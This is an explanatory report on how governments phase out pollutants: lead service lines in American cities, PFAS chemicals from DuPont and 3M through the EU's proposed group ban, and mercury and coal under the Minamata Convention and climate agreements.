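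Flint's records of pipe materials were old and often wrong, so Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz of the University of Michigan built a statistical model that used a home's age, value and location, along with the results of earlier digs, to predict whether it had a lead line. In 2017, when crews largely followed the model, about 70% of the homes where they dug had pipes that needed replacing. In 2018 a new contractor stopped using the model, and the rate fell to about 15%. Some residents had preferred digging without the model because they didn't trust a prediction that their own pipe was safe. Flint finished its court-ordered replacements in 2025, about five years late.

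### Newark and Chicago

Newark, New Jersey, exceeded the federal lead limit in 2017 after a change in the acidity of its water weakened its corrosion treatment. The city first planned to replace its lead lines over most of a decade and charge owners up to $1,000 each. In 2019 Essex County borrowed $120 million for the work, which let the city replace the lines at no charge to owners. Most of Newark's residents rent, and many landlords were hard to reach, so the city council made replacement compulsory and let crews in without the owner's permission. Crews could then work down a street house by house. They replaced more than 23,000 lines in under three years, according to Focal News.

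Chicago has more lead lines than any other American city, partly because its plumbing code required lead for most homes until the federal ban. Grist found that the city replaced about 15,000 lines between 2021 and 2025. Only 3% of those replacements were part of its block-by-block programme, and most of the others were emergency repairs to leaks and breaks.

| | Newark | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Lead lines at the start | about 23,000 | more than 400,000 |
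| Lines replaced | nearly all, in under three years | about 18,000 by November 2026 |
| Average cost per line | under $10,000 | about $31,000 |
| Who pays | the city, mostly with county borrowing | the city in its own programmes; owners who arrange the work themselves |
| Access to private property | no owner's permission needed | owner must agree |

Chicago officials partly blame labour for the cost of replacing lead service lines. But a union plumber's base wage is about $100 an hour in Chicago, $97 in Minneapolis and $121 in New York, and the other two cities pay less than half as much per line as Chicago, according to a WBEZ investigation quoted in *It's the management* (Miller, 2026). Grist, which carried out the investigation with WBEZ and Inside Climate News, attributes the cost more to inefficient early contracts, complicated permits and replacing lines one at a time. Homeowners who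 don't want to wait for the city have paid or been quoted $22,000 to $25,000, and one couple was told that permits alone could cost $5,000 to $7,000.

Replacing lead lines a block at a time would lower Chicago's costs, but probably by less than supporters hope. It saves Milwaukee nearly $2,000 a line, while Chicago's average of $31,000 is $18,500 above the national average estimated by CDM Smith. Chicago's own figures are hard to use because officials put block work at about $34,000 a line and single replacements at $39,000, both above the city's average. Either some other programme is much cheaper or some of the numbers are wrong, and the water department did not explain which.

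Access to private property may affect the speed of replacement more than its cost. In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill, written at the water department's request, that would let city plumbers replace private lines without the owner's permission, much as Newark's crews could. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

### The pace Chicago needs

Under the 2024 rule Chicago has until 2047. If about 390,000 lines remain at the end of 2026, the city has 21 years to replace them:

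390,000/21 ≈ 18,600 lines a year

Chicago has been replacing about 3,000 lead service lines a year, and at that rate it would finish in about 130 years. To finish by 2047, it needs to work six times as fast, starting now. A city can't hire and train that many crews immediately, and a slow start leaves more lines to replace in later years. If Chicago increases its output steadily, it will have to replace about 1,400 more lines each year than the year before, reaching nearly 33,000 in 2047.

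Chicago would need to replace about 5% of its present stock of lead lines each year, a much smaller share than the roughly one third that Newark replaced annually, but Newark had its money at the start. At $31,000 a line, Chicago's remaining work would cost about $12 billion, compared with $4.9 billion at CDM Smith's average cost per line. Focal News reports that the $15 billion Congress approved for lead pipes in 2021 expires in December 2026 with no clear replacement. Illinois has received $1.18 billion in federal money for this work, more than any other state. If Chicago had received all of that money, it would pay for about 38,000 lines at the city's current price.

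## PFAS: a phase-out under way

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a group of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals. Governments have to deal with new production of PFAS and old pollution at the same time, whereas Congress banned new lead pipes nearly forty years before the EPA ordered cities to dig up the old ones. Factories still make the chemicals for products such as raincoats and computer chips, while water companies are already paying to filter them out of drinking water. The large Western manufacturers have stopped making the two most studied, PFOA and PFOS, and the European Union is deciding whether to ban nearly all the others.

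### The carbon–fluorine bond

All PFAS contain carbon–fluorine bonds, which the European Commission's *PFAS pollution* ranks among the strongest in organic chemistry. Breaking one takes about 485 kilojoules per mole, compared with about 330 for the carbon–chlorine bond that ultraviolet light splits in a CFC. PFAS therefore withstand heat and harsh chemicals. Fluorine also holds its electrons so tightly that a fluorinated surface barely attracts water or grease, and both run off.

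Roy Plunkett, a DuPont chemist, discovered the plastic PTFE in 1938 while working on refrigerants, and DuPont sold it as Teflon. To make PTFE, whose molecules are very long chains, DuPont used PFOA, a much smaller molecule with eight carbon atoms. PFOA kept the PTFE particles suspended in water as they formed, because one end of the PFOA molecule mixes with water and the rest repels it. DuPont bought its PFOA from 3M, which used the related PFOS chemistry in Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam.

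The same bonds prevent bacteria, sunlight and the human liver from breaking down the fluorinated part of the molecule. PFOA and PFOS also attach to proteins in the blood, and people take roughly three years to clear half the PFOA they have absorbed and roughly five years to clear half the PFOS.

### 3M gives up PFOS

In the late 1990s 3M tested samples from American blood banks, expecting them to be clean enough to compare with its workers' blood, and found PFOS in nearly all of them. To find blood without PFOS, its scientists had to use samples taken before the company sold these products, including some from Korean War recruits. Clair Patterson had earlier had similar trouble finding samples uncontaminated by lead.

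On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, including PFOA. The company maintained that the chemicals did not endanger health, but the EPA had seen the blood results and animal studies and was ready to act if 3M did not. The products brought in about 2% of 3M's sales, the same share that CFCs had contributed at DuPont.

After 3M's withdrawal, DuPont still needed PFOA for Teflon, so in 2002 it began making its own in Fayetteville, North Carolina.

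### The C8 lawsuit and its health study

DuPont used PFOA, which its staff called "C8", to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1984 the company found PFOA in local tap water but did not tell residents. Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a stream that ran from a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, found the evidence about PFOA in DuPont's files, and in 2001 he brought a second suit for everyone who drank from six contaminated water supplies in West Virginia and Ohio.

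DuPont settled the second suit in 2004. It agreed to pay for water filters and to fund a panel of three epidemiologists, acceptable to both sides, who would decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to each of a range of diseases. A probable link meant that the evidence made a connection more likely than not. If the panel found one, DuPont could no longer argue in court that PFOA was incapable of causing that disease in these residents. It would also have to pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring.

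The residents' lawyers put $70 million of the settlement into a health survey. Anyone who completed a questionnaire and gave blood received $400, and 69,030 people took part in 2005 and 2006. They were a large majority of those eligible, which reduced the risk that sick or worried people would be overrepresented. The participants' median PFOA level was 28 nanograms per millilitre of blood (ng/mL), about seven times the typical American level.

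A single blood test can mislead because a high PFOA level may be the result of failing kidneys rather than the cause. The panel therefore also estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions and where the person had lived, and compared it with medical histories from about 32,000 adults. By 2012 it had found probable links to six conditions: high cholesterol, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, kidney cancer, testicular cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to many others, including diabetes, stroke and birth defects.

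The evidence on cancer was numerically the weakest of the six. Vaughn Barry, Andrea Winquist and Kyle Steenland reported in 2013 that the most exposed quarter had about three times the testicular cancer risk of the least exposed quarter, based on only 17 cases. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as a human carcinogen in 2023. It relied mainly on animal experiments and on biological changes in exposed people, because it still considered the direct evidence from human cancers limited.

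There is much less evidence for most other PFAS. According to the National Law Review (2026), a rapid review by the UK Health Security Agency found too little evidence to decide whether long-term exposure causes illness in communities near PFAS plants. The review did find signs that PFOS is associated with lower birthweight.

In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, which DuPont had created from its fluorine business in 2015, paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 residents' injury claims. The science panel had made these claims much easier to bring, because each resident no longer had to prove that PFOA could cause the disease.

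### Replacing PFOA with GenX

In 2006 the EPA asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to cut their PFOA emissions and the PFOA in their products by 95% by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. All eight joined this stewardship programme and reported meeting its goals. But the programme was voluntary, and it did not apply to manufacturers elsewhere or specify what could replace PFOA.

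DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a shorter molecule with an oxygen atom in its chain. People excrete GenX much faster than PFOA, but its fluorinated carbons are just as hard to break down in a river. In 2009 the EPA allowed DuPont to make GenX if it captured 99% of the emissions. That condition did not cover GenX formed as a by-product of other processes, and the Fayetteville plant had been releasing this by-product into the Cape Fear River for decades.

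Mei Sun, Detlef Knappe and their colleagues reported in 2016 that river water entering a treatment plant downstream contained an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX. Ordinary treatment removed almost none of it. The EPA later set a limit of 10 parts per trillion for GenX in drinking water.

GenX is probably less harmful than the same amount of PFOA. In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and in 2024 it lowered the figure for PFOA to 0.03 nanograms. GenX was still a regrettable substitution, because it left people in the lower Cape Fear region with another persistent chemical in their water.

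### Why regulating one substance at a time failed

A manufacturer can slightly alter a PFAS molecule and sell it as a different substance, and the regulator then has to start again. In the EU, assessing the hazards of a single PFAS takes six years on average and restricting one takes nearly five, according to European Court of Auditors figures cited in G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne”*. At five years each, an agency restricting 50 substances at a time would need 1,000 years to restrict 10,000.

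Regulators also lack the information they need to begin. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register a chemical only if they make or import at least a tonne a year, and it exempts polymers. Boursorama's *PFAS : le bouclier réglementaire de l'UE présente "de nombreuses failles"* (2026) reports the auditors' conclusion that most PFAS are therefore unregistered. Even PTFE, which millions of people cook with, is exempt because it is a polymer.

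### Blood levels after the first withdrawals

Action against individual PFAS did reduce exposure to those substances. The American health survey that had tracked lead found that average PFOS in blood fell from 30.4 ng/mL in 1999–2000 to 4.3 ng/mL in 2017–18 (86%). Over the same period, PFOA fell from 5.2 to 1.4 ng/mL (73%).

PFOS fell almost as fast as the human body allows. If Americans had taken in no more PFOS after 2000, and each person lost half every five years, the share left after 18 years would have been

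share left = 0.5^(18/5) ≈ 8%

The actual share was 14%. Some exposure clearly continued, but most of it must have ended soon after 3M stopped production, years before the country had an enforceable limit on PFOS in drinking water.

European results are similar for the older chemicals. In 2025, campaigners and the Danish environment ministry tested the blood of 24 European politicians and senior officials and found PFAS in all of them. The European Environmental Bureau's *EU leaders contaminated with PFAS “forever chemicals”* reports that half exceeded a level above which health effects cannot be ruled out. The group was small and hand-picked, so its results can't be generalized to all Europeans, but the Bureau also cites population data showing that restricted PFAS are declining while some others are rising.

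### The water settlements and 3M's second withdrawal

Companies that had stopped making PFOA and PFOS still faced claims for the pollution they had caused. In June 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion by 2036. DuPont and two companies descended from it, Chemours and Corteva, together agreed to pay $1.185 billion. Neither settlement covers people who say PFAS made them ill.

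The two settlements are unlikely to pay for all the filtering. Spread over 13 years, they come to at most about $1.05 billion a year before lawyers' fees, while the EPA has estimated that meeting its 2024 limits will cost about $1.5 billion a year. Water companies will also have to keep replacing their filters after the payments end.

In December 2022, while these cases were pending, 3M promised to stop all PFAS manufacturing by the end of 2025 and to work to remove PFAS from its products by then. PFAS manufacturing then brought in about $1.3 billion a year, or 4% of its sales. The company appears to have stopped manufacturing PFAS on time, but it has not fully removed them from its products. During 2025 it told investors that production would end by the deadline, but that parts it bought from other companies, such as circuit boards, batteries and seals, might contain PFAS after that.

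That remaining use shows how deeply other manufacturers have embedded PFAS. Although 3M could close its own plants, it could not redesign every component its suppliers sold. Chemours and producers in Asia still make fluoropolymers, the class of plastics that includes PTFE, so 3M's customers could buy from them instead.

### The European proposal to ban PFAS as a group

In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed to restrict PFAS as a group. According to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026), the proposal covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated methyl group (CF₃) or methylene group (CF₂), apart from a few types that break down completely. Shortening the chain or adding an oxygen atom, as DuPont did with GenX, would not take a substance outside this definition. The definition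 also includes HFC-134a, the refrigerant that replaced CFC-12 in cars. A separate EU restriction covers firefighting foam (AIHA, 2026).

Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) examined the proposal. The Committee for Risk Assessment concluded in March 2026 that existing rules do not control PFAS emissions well enough. According to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026), the committee estimated that a comprehensive restriction would reduce emissions by about 96% over 30 years. Sunlight gradually destroys the CFCs already in the air, but PFAS hardly break down, so even this reduction would only slow their accumulation in the environment.

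The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis weighed the costs and, in a draft opinion also from March, doubted that 18 months would be long enough for industries without substitutes (Mondaq's *PFAS In The EU*, 2026). The draft drew 3,511 comments, including more than 1,000 from Germany and about 600 from Japan (de la Flor Tejero, *ECHAs update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the committee adopted its final opinion, which supports a ban on the whole group with exemptions for particular uses. It now considers 18 months generally appropriate as the default transition. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) describes the longer periods, which would last 6.5 or 13.5 years. If the rules took effect in July 2027, they would produce these dates:

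| Use | Transition | Ban applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 18 months | January 2029 |
| Shorter exemption | 6.5 years | January 2034 |
| Longer exemption | 13.5 years | January 2041 |
| Eight sectors awaiting evaluation | Temporary exemption, length undecided | Not set |

The eight sectors are printing, sealing, machinery, further medical uses, military uses, explosives, technical textiles and a broad category of industrial uses such as solvents and catalysts. The proposing countries added them in 2025, after the first consultation. The committee did not assess them in detail and wants every use in them exempted until someone does. The sectors that the committees did assess still account for more than 90% of PFAS emissions and volumes, according to Enes and Mezzasalma's *Next steps ECHA assessment PFAS universal restriction under REACH*.

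A larger uncertainty is how many other exemptions the ban will need. The committee said that the exemptions it had found justified were necessary but might not be enough, and that it lacked the data to specify others. The European Commission must therefore decide what else to exempt while companies lobby for exemptions for their own products.

The formal process for the EU's universal PFAS restriction began in July 2021, and the scientific stage took almost five and a half years (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). That is only slightly longer than the EU usually takes to restrict one PFAS. Even if the Commission and member states need two more years, regulating PFAS as a group will have taken far less time per substance than restricting them one at a time.

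### The dispute over exemptions

Chemical companies want a narrower law. A trade association argues that some PFAS are indispensable and that governments should ban only those with a proven, uncontrolled risk, according to a *Der Spiegel* report cited in UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow PFAS regulation*. Drug makers have warned that they will move production out of Europe unless medicines get lasting exemptions, Boursorama (2026) reports.

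The industry's strongest case is for fluoropolymers. Their molecules are mostly too large for the body to absorb, and the risk committee accepts that evidence of their toxicity, spread through the environment and build-up in animals is limited. But the committee also counted the smaller PFAS that escape when fluoropolymers are made and disposed of. Residents around Parkersburg were drinking a chemical used to make PTFE, the nonstick coating on pans, so production can be harmful even if the finished pan is safe. A rule that required proof of harm for each substance would also exempt most PFAS by default, because few have been tested for safety.

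Environmental groups accept some exemptions but want them to be specific and temporary. Greenpeace objects to exempting whole sectors because it would reward companies that had put off finding substitutes (News.at's *Wissenschaftliche Prüfung für PFAS-Verbot in der EU abgeschlossen*). This worry is reasonable for the eight sectors, since a temporary exemption without an end date gives companies little reason to find substitutes quickly. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by setting time limits on its exemptions for asthma inhalers.

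Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway have called for an EU-wide restriction on PFAS. Germany, which helped to write the 2023 proposal, is not among them. The eight governments cite a Commission estimate that stopping PFAS pollution at its source would save €110 billion by 2040, while treating polluted water would cost more than €1 trillion. Without waiting for the EU, France has banned PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing since January 2026, and Sweden plans to ban PFAS in everyday products (Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing ‘forever chemicals’ sooner than EU*, 2026).

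The Commission has promised to ban PFAS in ordinary consumer goods, with exceptions for sectors such as defence and health. Its position on industrial uses is less clear. The National Law Review describes unconfirmed reports that the Commission may split the restriction into a consumer part and an industrial part, which could delay the industrial part, the harder of the two. An alliance led by the Commission has also put PTFE on a draft list of critical chemicals. *Chemical reaction*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory based on released documents, found that Chemours had held more high-level meetings with the Commission about the restriction than any other lobbyist.

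The day before the final opinion, the European Court of Auditors published *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), which criticised slow regulation and weak enforcement. A third of member states told the auditors that they made no targeted checks on compliance with existing PFAS rules. A ban on thousands of substances in millions of products would be much harder to police. Illegal CFC-11 in China went unnoticed for years under a treaty that required monitoring only a few dozen factories.

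The auditors also calculated that a person could exceed the tolerable weekly intake by eating about three eggs (181 grams) with the maximum PFAS content the law allows (The Brussels Times' *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*). The European Food Safety Authority sets that intake at 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 308 nanograms for someone weighing 70 kilograms, and eggs may contain up to 1.7 nanograms per gram. The calculation shows that the legal limit is lax, but it doesn't describe a typical diet because most eggs contain far less PFAS.

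The Commission now has three months to draft the restriction, and member states will then vote on it. White & Case expects adoption in 2027 (*Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, 2026).

### American limits and Superfund liability

The United States has no comparable plan to ban PFAS as a group. Federal policy concentrates on cleaning up a few of them. In April 2024 the EPA listed PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which can make a company pay for cleaning up pollution that was legal when it occurred. The Trump administration kept the listing, and a federal appeals court has upheld it, rejecting industry's claim that it had no legal basis, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules*. Water utilities worry that they could also be liable, because their used filters contain the PFAS they have removed. The EPA has said it does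 not intend to pursue utilities, but polluters can still sue them for a share of the cost.

In April 2024, the EPA set the first national drinking-water limits for PFAS. It allowed 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each of GenX and two other PFAS, with a further limit on mixtures. In May 2025, the new administration said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and withdraw the rest.

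Under that policy, federal limits would cover the two chemicals that American manufacturers have already abandoned but not the one that replaced PFOA. The Safe Drinking Water Act may prohibit this, because it requires any revised standard to protect health at least as well as the one it replaces. The EPA argues that withdrawing the other limits is different from weakening them, because it did not follow the proper procedure when it set them.

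## Mercury and coal power: phase-downs that have stalled

The Minamata Convention, the global treaty on mercury, is as uneven as the planned American limits on PFAS. It sets dates for ending uses that already had good substitutes, but none for small-scale gold mining, the largest source of mercury in the air. Coal power has no treaty of its own. Governments only promised in 2021 to phase it down, and the world burns more coal now than it did then. Still, only part of each effort has stalled.

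### What the Minamata Convention requires

Mercury damages the brain and nerves, especially before birth. The Minamata Convention on Mercury is named after a Japanese city where a chemical factory discharged mercury into the bay for decades and poisoned thousands of people who ate the fish. Governments adopted the treaty in 2013, it took effect in 2017, and it has more than 150 members.

| Source of mercury | What members must do | Date |
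|---|---|---|
| Mercury mines | Close them | 15 years after joining (2032 for the first members) |
| Batteries, thermometers, some lamps and other products | Stop making and trading them | 2020 for many, with exemptions |
| Chlorine plants that use mercury | Stop using it | 2025 |
| Dental amalgam (fillings) | Stop making and trading it, with an exception for patients' needs | 2034 |
| PVC plants that use a mercury catalyst | Stop using it | Five years after members agree that a substitute is feasible |
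| Coal plants, smelters, cement works | Control emissions | No end date |
| Small-scale gold mining | Reduce mercury use | No end date |

The Minamata Convention's article *Artisanal and small-scale gold mining* requires countries where miners use mercury to "take steps to reduce and, where feasible, eliminate" its use. If the practice is more than insignificant, the government must write a national action plan, but it chooses its own targets. Such mining remains a permitted use of mercury, so a country can still legally import mercury for it.

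### How miners use mercury

A small-scale miner typically crushes the ore, washes away the lighter rock and stirs liquid mercury into the rest. The mercury sticks to the gold and forms a heavy paste. The miner squeezes the excess mercury out through a cloth and heats the paste with a torch until the remaining mercury boils off, leaving the gold. People nearby breathe the vapour. Some of the mercury ends up in rivers, where bacteria turn it into methylmercury, the form that builds up in fish.

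Extracting gold with mercury can be faster than other methods, according to Mongabay's *International mercury regulations fail to protect the environment, public health* (2023), and a miner without savings may need to sell gold the same day. Mercury is also cheap compared with gold, which passed $5,600 an ounce, or $180 a gram, in early 2026, according to Business Today's *Gold at record highs, crime at record levels*. If mercury costs $200 a kilogram, a miner who adds it only to washed ore might lose 1 gram, worth 20 cents, for each gram of gold. One who puts it into the mill with all the ore might lose 10 grams, worth $2. If mercury became ten times as expensive, these costs would rise to $2 and $20. The second miner would then have good reason to waste less mercury, but neither would have much reason to give it up.

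Mercury is easy to smuggle because a small volume can extract a lot of gold. One litre weighs 13.5 kilograms. If miners lose a gram of mercury for each gram of gold, that litre is enough to extract gold worth about $2.4 million. Skillings, a mining trade publication, reports illegal imports of more than 200 tonnes, which would fill less than half of a small shipping container. The treaty also leaves trade in mercury compounds largely unrestricted, and buyers can turn some of these back into metal.

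### Mercury-free methods and the price of gold

Shaking tables and centrifuges can separate gold by its weight. Some miners in the Philippines then melt the concentrate with borax, a cheap mineral that helps separate the gold from the remaining rock. But borax works best on fairly clean concentrate, and the equipment to produce that usually costs thousands of dollars. A plant that dissolves gold in cyanide recovers more of it but can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and cyanide, like mercury, is poisonous.

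A processing plant that recovers more gold than mercury does can pay for itself through the extra gold. If a load of ore contains 10 grams, a miner using mercury might recover 4. If a plant recovers 8 and keeps 2 as its fee, the miner gets 6, which is worth $360 more at $180 a gram. *Tackling illicit artisanal and small-scale gold mining* (Tait, 2026) proposes using this gain to draw miners to regulated plants. Tait writes for the World Gold Council, an industry body with an interest in bringing this gold into the formal market, but the argument about yield is sound. The proposal does assume that miners can reach the plant, trust its measurements and wait to be paid, and many unlicensed miners can't.

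A high gold price therefore makes better equipment more worthwhile, but it also brings in more people with no equipment. So far the second effect seems to have been much larger. Tait estimates that small-scale mining's share of world gold output has grown from 4% at the end of the 20th century to at least 20%, and that about 20 million people depend on it directly.

### Mercury emissions since 2010

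The Minamata Convention's *Draft OESG Scientific Report* (2026), which government-nominated scientists wrote for the treaty's first evaluation, has the newest figures. It estimates that human activity emitted 1,860 tonnes of mercury into the air in 2022, down from a peak of 1,980 tonnes in 2018. Gold mining accounted for half.

| Source | Change in emissions, 2010–2022 |
|---|---|
| Gold mining | +49% |
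| Cement | +26% |
| Metal production | +18% |
| Coal burning | −21% |
| Chlorine plants | −49% |

By these figures, gold mining released roughly 300 tonnes more mercury in 2022 than in 2010, while coal burning released about 90 tonnes less. Coal's emissions fell even though the world burned more coal, because filters and sulphur scrubbers also catch mercury.

The estimate for gold is much less certain than the others because nobody measures emissions from backstreet gold shops and some countries base their national totals on a small sample of mines. Zoï Environment Network (2024) reproduces earlier figures for 2015 that attribute 38% of emissions to gold mining and 21% to coal, but they come from a different inventory, so comparing them with the new shares doesn't reveal a trend. Air monitoring is also inconclusive. Mercury levels fell at about half of the 77 sites with at least five years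 of data and showed no trend at nearly all the rest, but most of the 77 sites are in the northern hemisphere, far from the main mining regions. Samplers in West and Central Africa found average levels about ten times the global average.

Phase-downs of mercury in products and chlorine plants have thus made more progress than "stalled" suggests, but emissions from gold mining have probably grown by about half.

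### The 2025 conference

At their November 2025 meeting in Geneva, members agreed to end the manufacture and trade of dental amalgam by 2034. Some 50 countries had already stopped using it, according to Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* (2025). African governments had proposed 2030, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that all but two members accepted that date. One held out for 2034 and the other wanted no date. Members have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so the slowest country largely decided the outcome.

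The exception for amalgam could also be wide. It applies whenever a dentist considers amalgam necessary for a patient. Unlike an exemption under the Montreal Protocol, it doesn't need other members' approval.

One country blocked an agreement on PVC. Its factories still use a mercury catalyst to make vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, although a study by the treaty's secretariat found that ethylene-based methods are available and feasible. If members had accepted this finding, the factories would have had to stop using mercury by 2030. The Bulletin's analysis describes the country only as upper-middle-income, with 70 such plants, but it is almost certainly China, which disputed the evidence in open session. Members will return to the question in June 2027. They also gave Bangladesh, India and Thailand five more years to phase out certain products.

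The decision on gold mining asks governments to submit their plans, review their progress and make gold supply chains easier to trace, but again sets no date. Funding is also short. The Global Environment Facility, the treaty's main fund, allocated $155.5 million for mercury over three years. Even if all of it had gone to gold mining, that would have been about $2.60 a year for each person who depends on the work. The fund's own evaluation office, GEF IEO, found that completed projects reduced mercury use in the areas they covered, so the approach can work on a small scale.

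### How "phase-out" became "phase-down"

The first draft of the decision at the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow called on governments to speed up the phase-out of coal. A later draft narrowed this to "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that don't capture their carbon dioxide. In the closing session on 13 November, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, proposed replacing "phase-out" with "phase-down", and China supported him. Yadav argued that developing countries still had to overcome poverty and were entitled to a fair share of the remaining carbon budget. Several governments objected but accepted the change to save the rest of the agreement.

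India reasonably objected that the text singled out coal, the main fuel for electricity in India and China, and made no similar demand about oil and gas, on which richer countries rely more. The change in wording also mattered less than the dispute over it suggested. Neither version contained a date, a limit for any country or a penalty, so even the stronger one would not have created a scheduled phase-out.

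China had made a more specific promise three days earlier, when it told the United States that it would phase down coal consumption in its 2026–2030 plan. The plan came out in early 2026 and, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026), replaced the earlier goal of "gradually phasing down" coal with "promoting a peak".

### Coal use and new plants

World coal use reached a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026*.

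| | Coal used in 2025, million tonnes | Change from 2024 | Expected change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8,840 | +0.3% | +1.2% |
| China | 4,956 | 0% | +1% |
| India | 1,299 | −1% | +4.2% |
| United States | 410 | +9.5% | −7% |

Growth in world coal use has slowed every year since 2021, when it was 7.7% (IEA, *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025*, 2025, for the years to 2024). The later increases add up to about 9% more coal used in 2025 than in 2021, the year of the Glasgow promise. The IEA had expected coal use to fall in 2026, but war in the Middle East raised the price of gas, and an unusually strong El Niño increased demand for cooling and reduced hydropower. The agency now expects a fall of 0.4% in 2027 if the conflict eases.

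Global Energy Monitor, a group that tracks coal plants and supports the move to clean energy, counts 97.4 gigawatts of new coal capacity in 2025, the most since 2015. China built 78.1 gigawatts of it and India built 10. Yet the world's coal plants generated 0.6% less electricity than in 2024, because the average plant ran for fewer hours.

World coal use has levelled off at a record high, so the phase-down has more or less stalled. But the number of countries with coal plants planned or under construction fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2025, and China and India account for 95% of the capacity now under construction.

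### How Britain stopped burning coal for power

Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and about 2% in 2020. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. A carbon tax caused much of the early decline. From 2015 power companies paid about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide on top of the European carbon price.

A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a modern gas plant about 0.36. Suppose fuel for a megawatt-hour costs £20 at the coal plant and £26 at the gas plant. With the £18 tax, the totals are:

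coal: 20 + 0.9 × 18 = £36.20

gas: 26 + 0.36 × 18 = £32.48

The tax makes gas power cheaper than coal power, so the gas plant runs first. If the price of gas doubled, the tax would have to exceed about £59 a tonne to have the same effect. This is why some countries returned to coal in 2026 when gas was expensive. South Korea's coal plants generated 30% more electricity in the first quarter than a year earlier, partly because few of its nuclear reactors were available.

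Britain also had several advantages that a tax can't create. It had built many gas plants in the 1990s, so companies could switch without waiting for new ones. Most of its coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and under European pollution rules their owners had to install expensive new equipment or close them. Demand for electricity was falling, so new wind farms replaced coal instead of just covering growth. Most of the mining jobs had disappeared in the bitter pit closures of the 1980s and 1990s, so few people were left to defend the industry.

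The British government promised only in November 2015 to close the remaining coal plants by 2025, and it later brought the date forward by a year. Like the American ban on leaded gasoline in 1996, the deadline ended the use of a technology that was already in steep decline.

### Why China and India keep building

China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and its demand grew by 5% in 2025. That growth, about 500 terawatt-hours, is well above Britain's annual consumption. Clean energy covered all of the growth, and coal generation fell by 1.2%. India's coal generation fell by 2.9%, partly because an early and long monsoon filled reservoirs and reduced the need for cooling.

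Chinese officials justify new coal plants as backup for days with little wind or sun, and the power shortages of 2021–22 give them some reason to want it. The government pays plants for being available, whether or not they run. This could help a phase-down, because an idle coal plant does almost no harm. But Global Energy Monitor argues that the payments also prop up new construction. Low use of China's existing plants supports this argument. They ran at an average of 52% of capacity in 2025, and that could fall to 42% if companies build everything now permitted or under construction. If China needed only backup, it could keep old plants for that instead of building new ones.

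New plants also give their owners a reason to resist closure for decades. The coal plants that China retired in 2025 were 27 years old on average, compared with 47 in the European Union. Even if it retired at 27, a plant that opened in 2025 would run until 2052.

Neither China nor India has much cheap gas of its own. China has had a national carbon market since 2021, but it gives power plants most of their permits free, in proportion to the electricity they produce. This favours efficient coal plants over inefficient ones but does little to help wind farms. Coal mining employs more than two million people in China. In India, the railways earn a large share of their freight income from carrying coal and use freight profits to keep passenger fares low, so coal also benefits passengers in states that have no mines.

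Rich countries have delayed closures too. About 70% of the units due to retire worldwide in 2025 stayed open. In the United States, federal emergency orders kept five plants running. European governments mostly postponed closures after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the EU's coal power is still more than 40% below its 2022 level, according to *New coal plants hit ‘10-year’ global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026).

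### What stronger agreements could have changed

A deadline for mercury in gold mining would probably have achieved little by itself. The Philippines banned mercury in small-scale mining in 2012, but miners there still use it. The main obstacle is economic. In the town of Paracale, about four fifths of residents rely on gold mining, according to Eco-Business' *Gold rush in Asia fuels mercury pollution*, so strict enforcement would threaten most families' income. Stricter rules could still have helped by banning imports of mercury for mining and covering mercury compounds too, since customs officers can watch ports more easily than millions of miners.

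The treaty text is the main obstacle to phasing out mercury in PVC production. Other countries use the substitute, and inspectors would need to check only about 70 plants. Converting them would be expensive for China, but the cost would fall on an industry that could plan for it. If members could set a date by a two-thirds vote, as they can for chemicals already covered by the Montreal Protocol, they would probably have done so in 2025.

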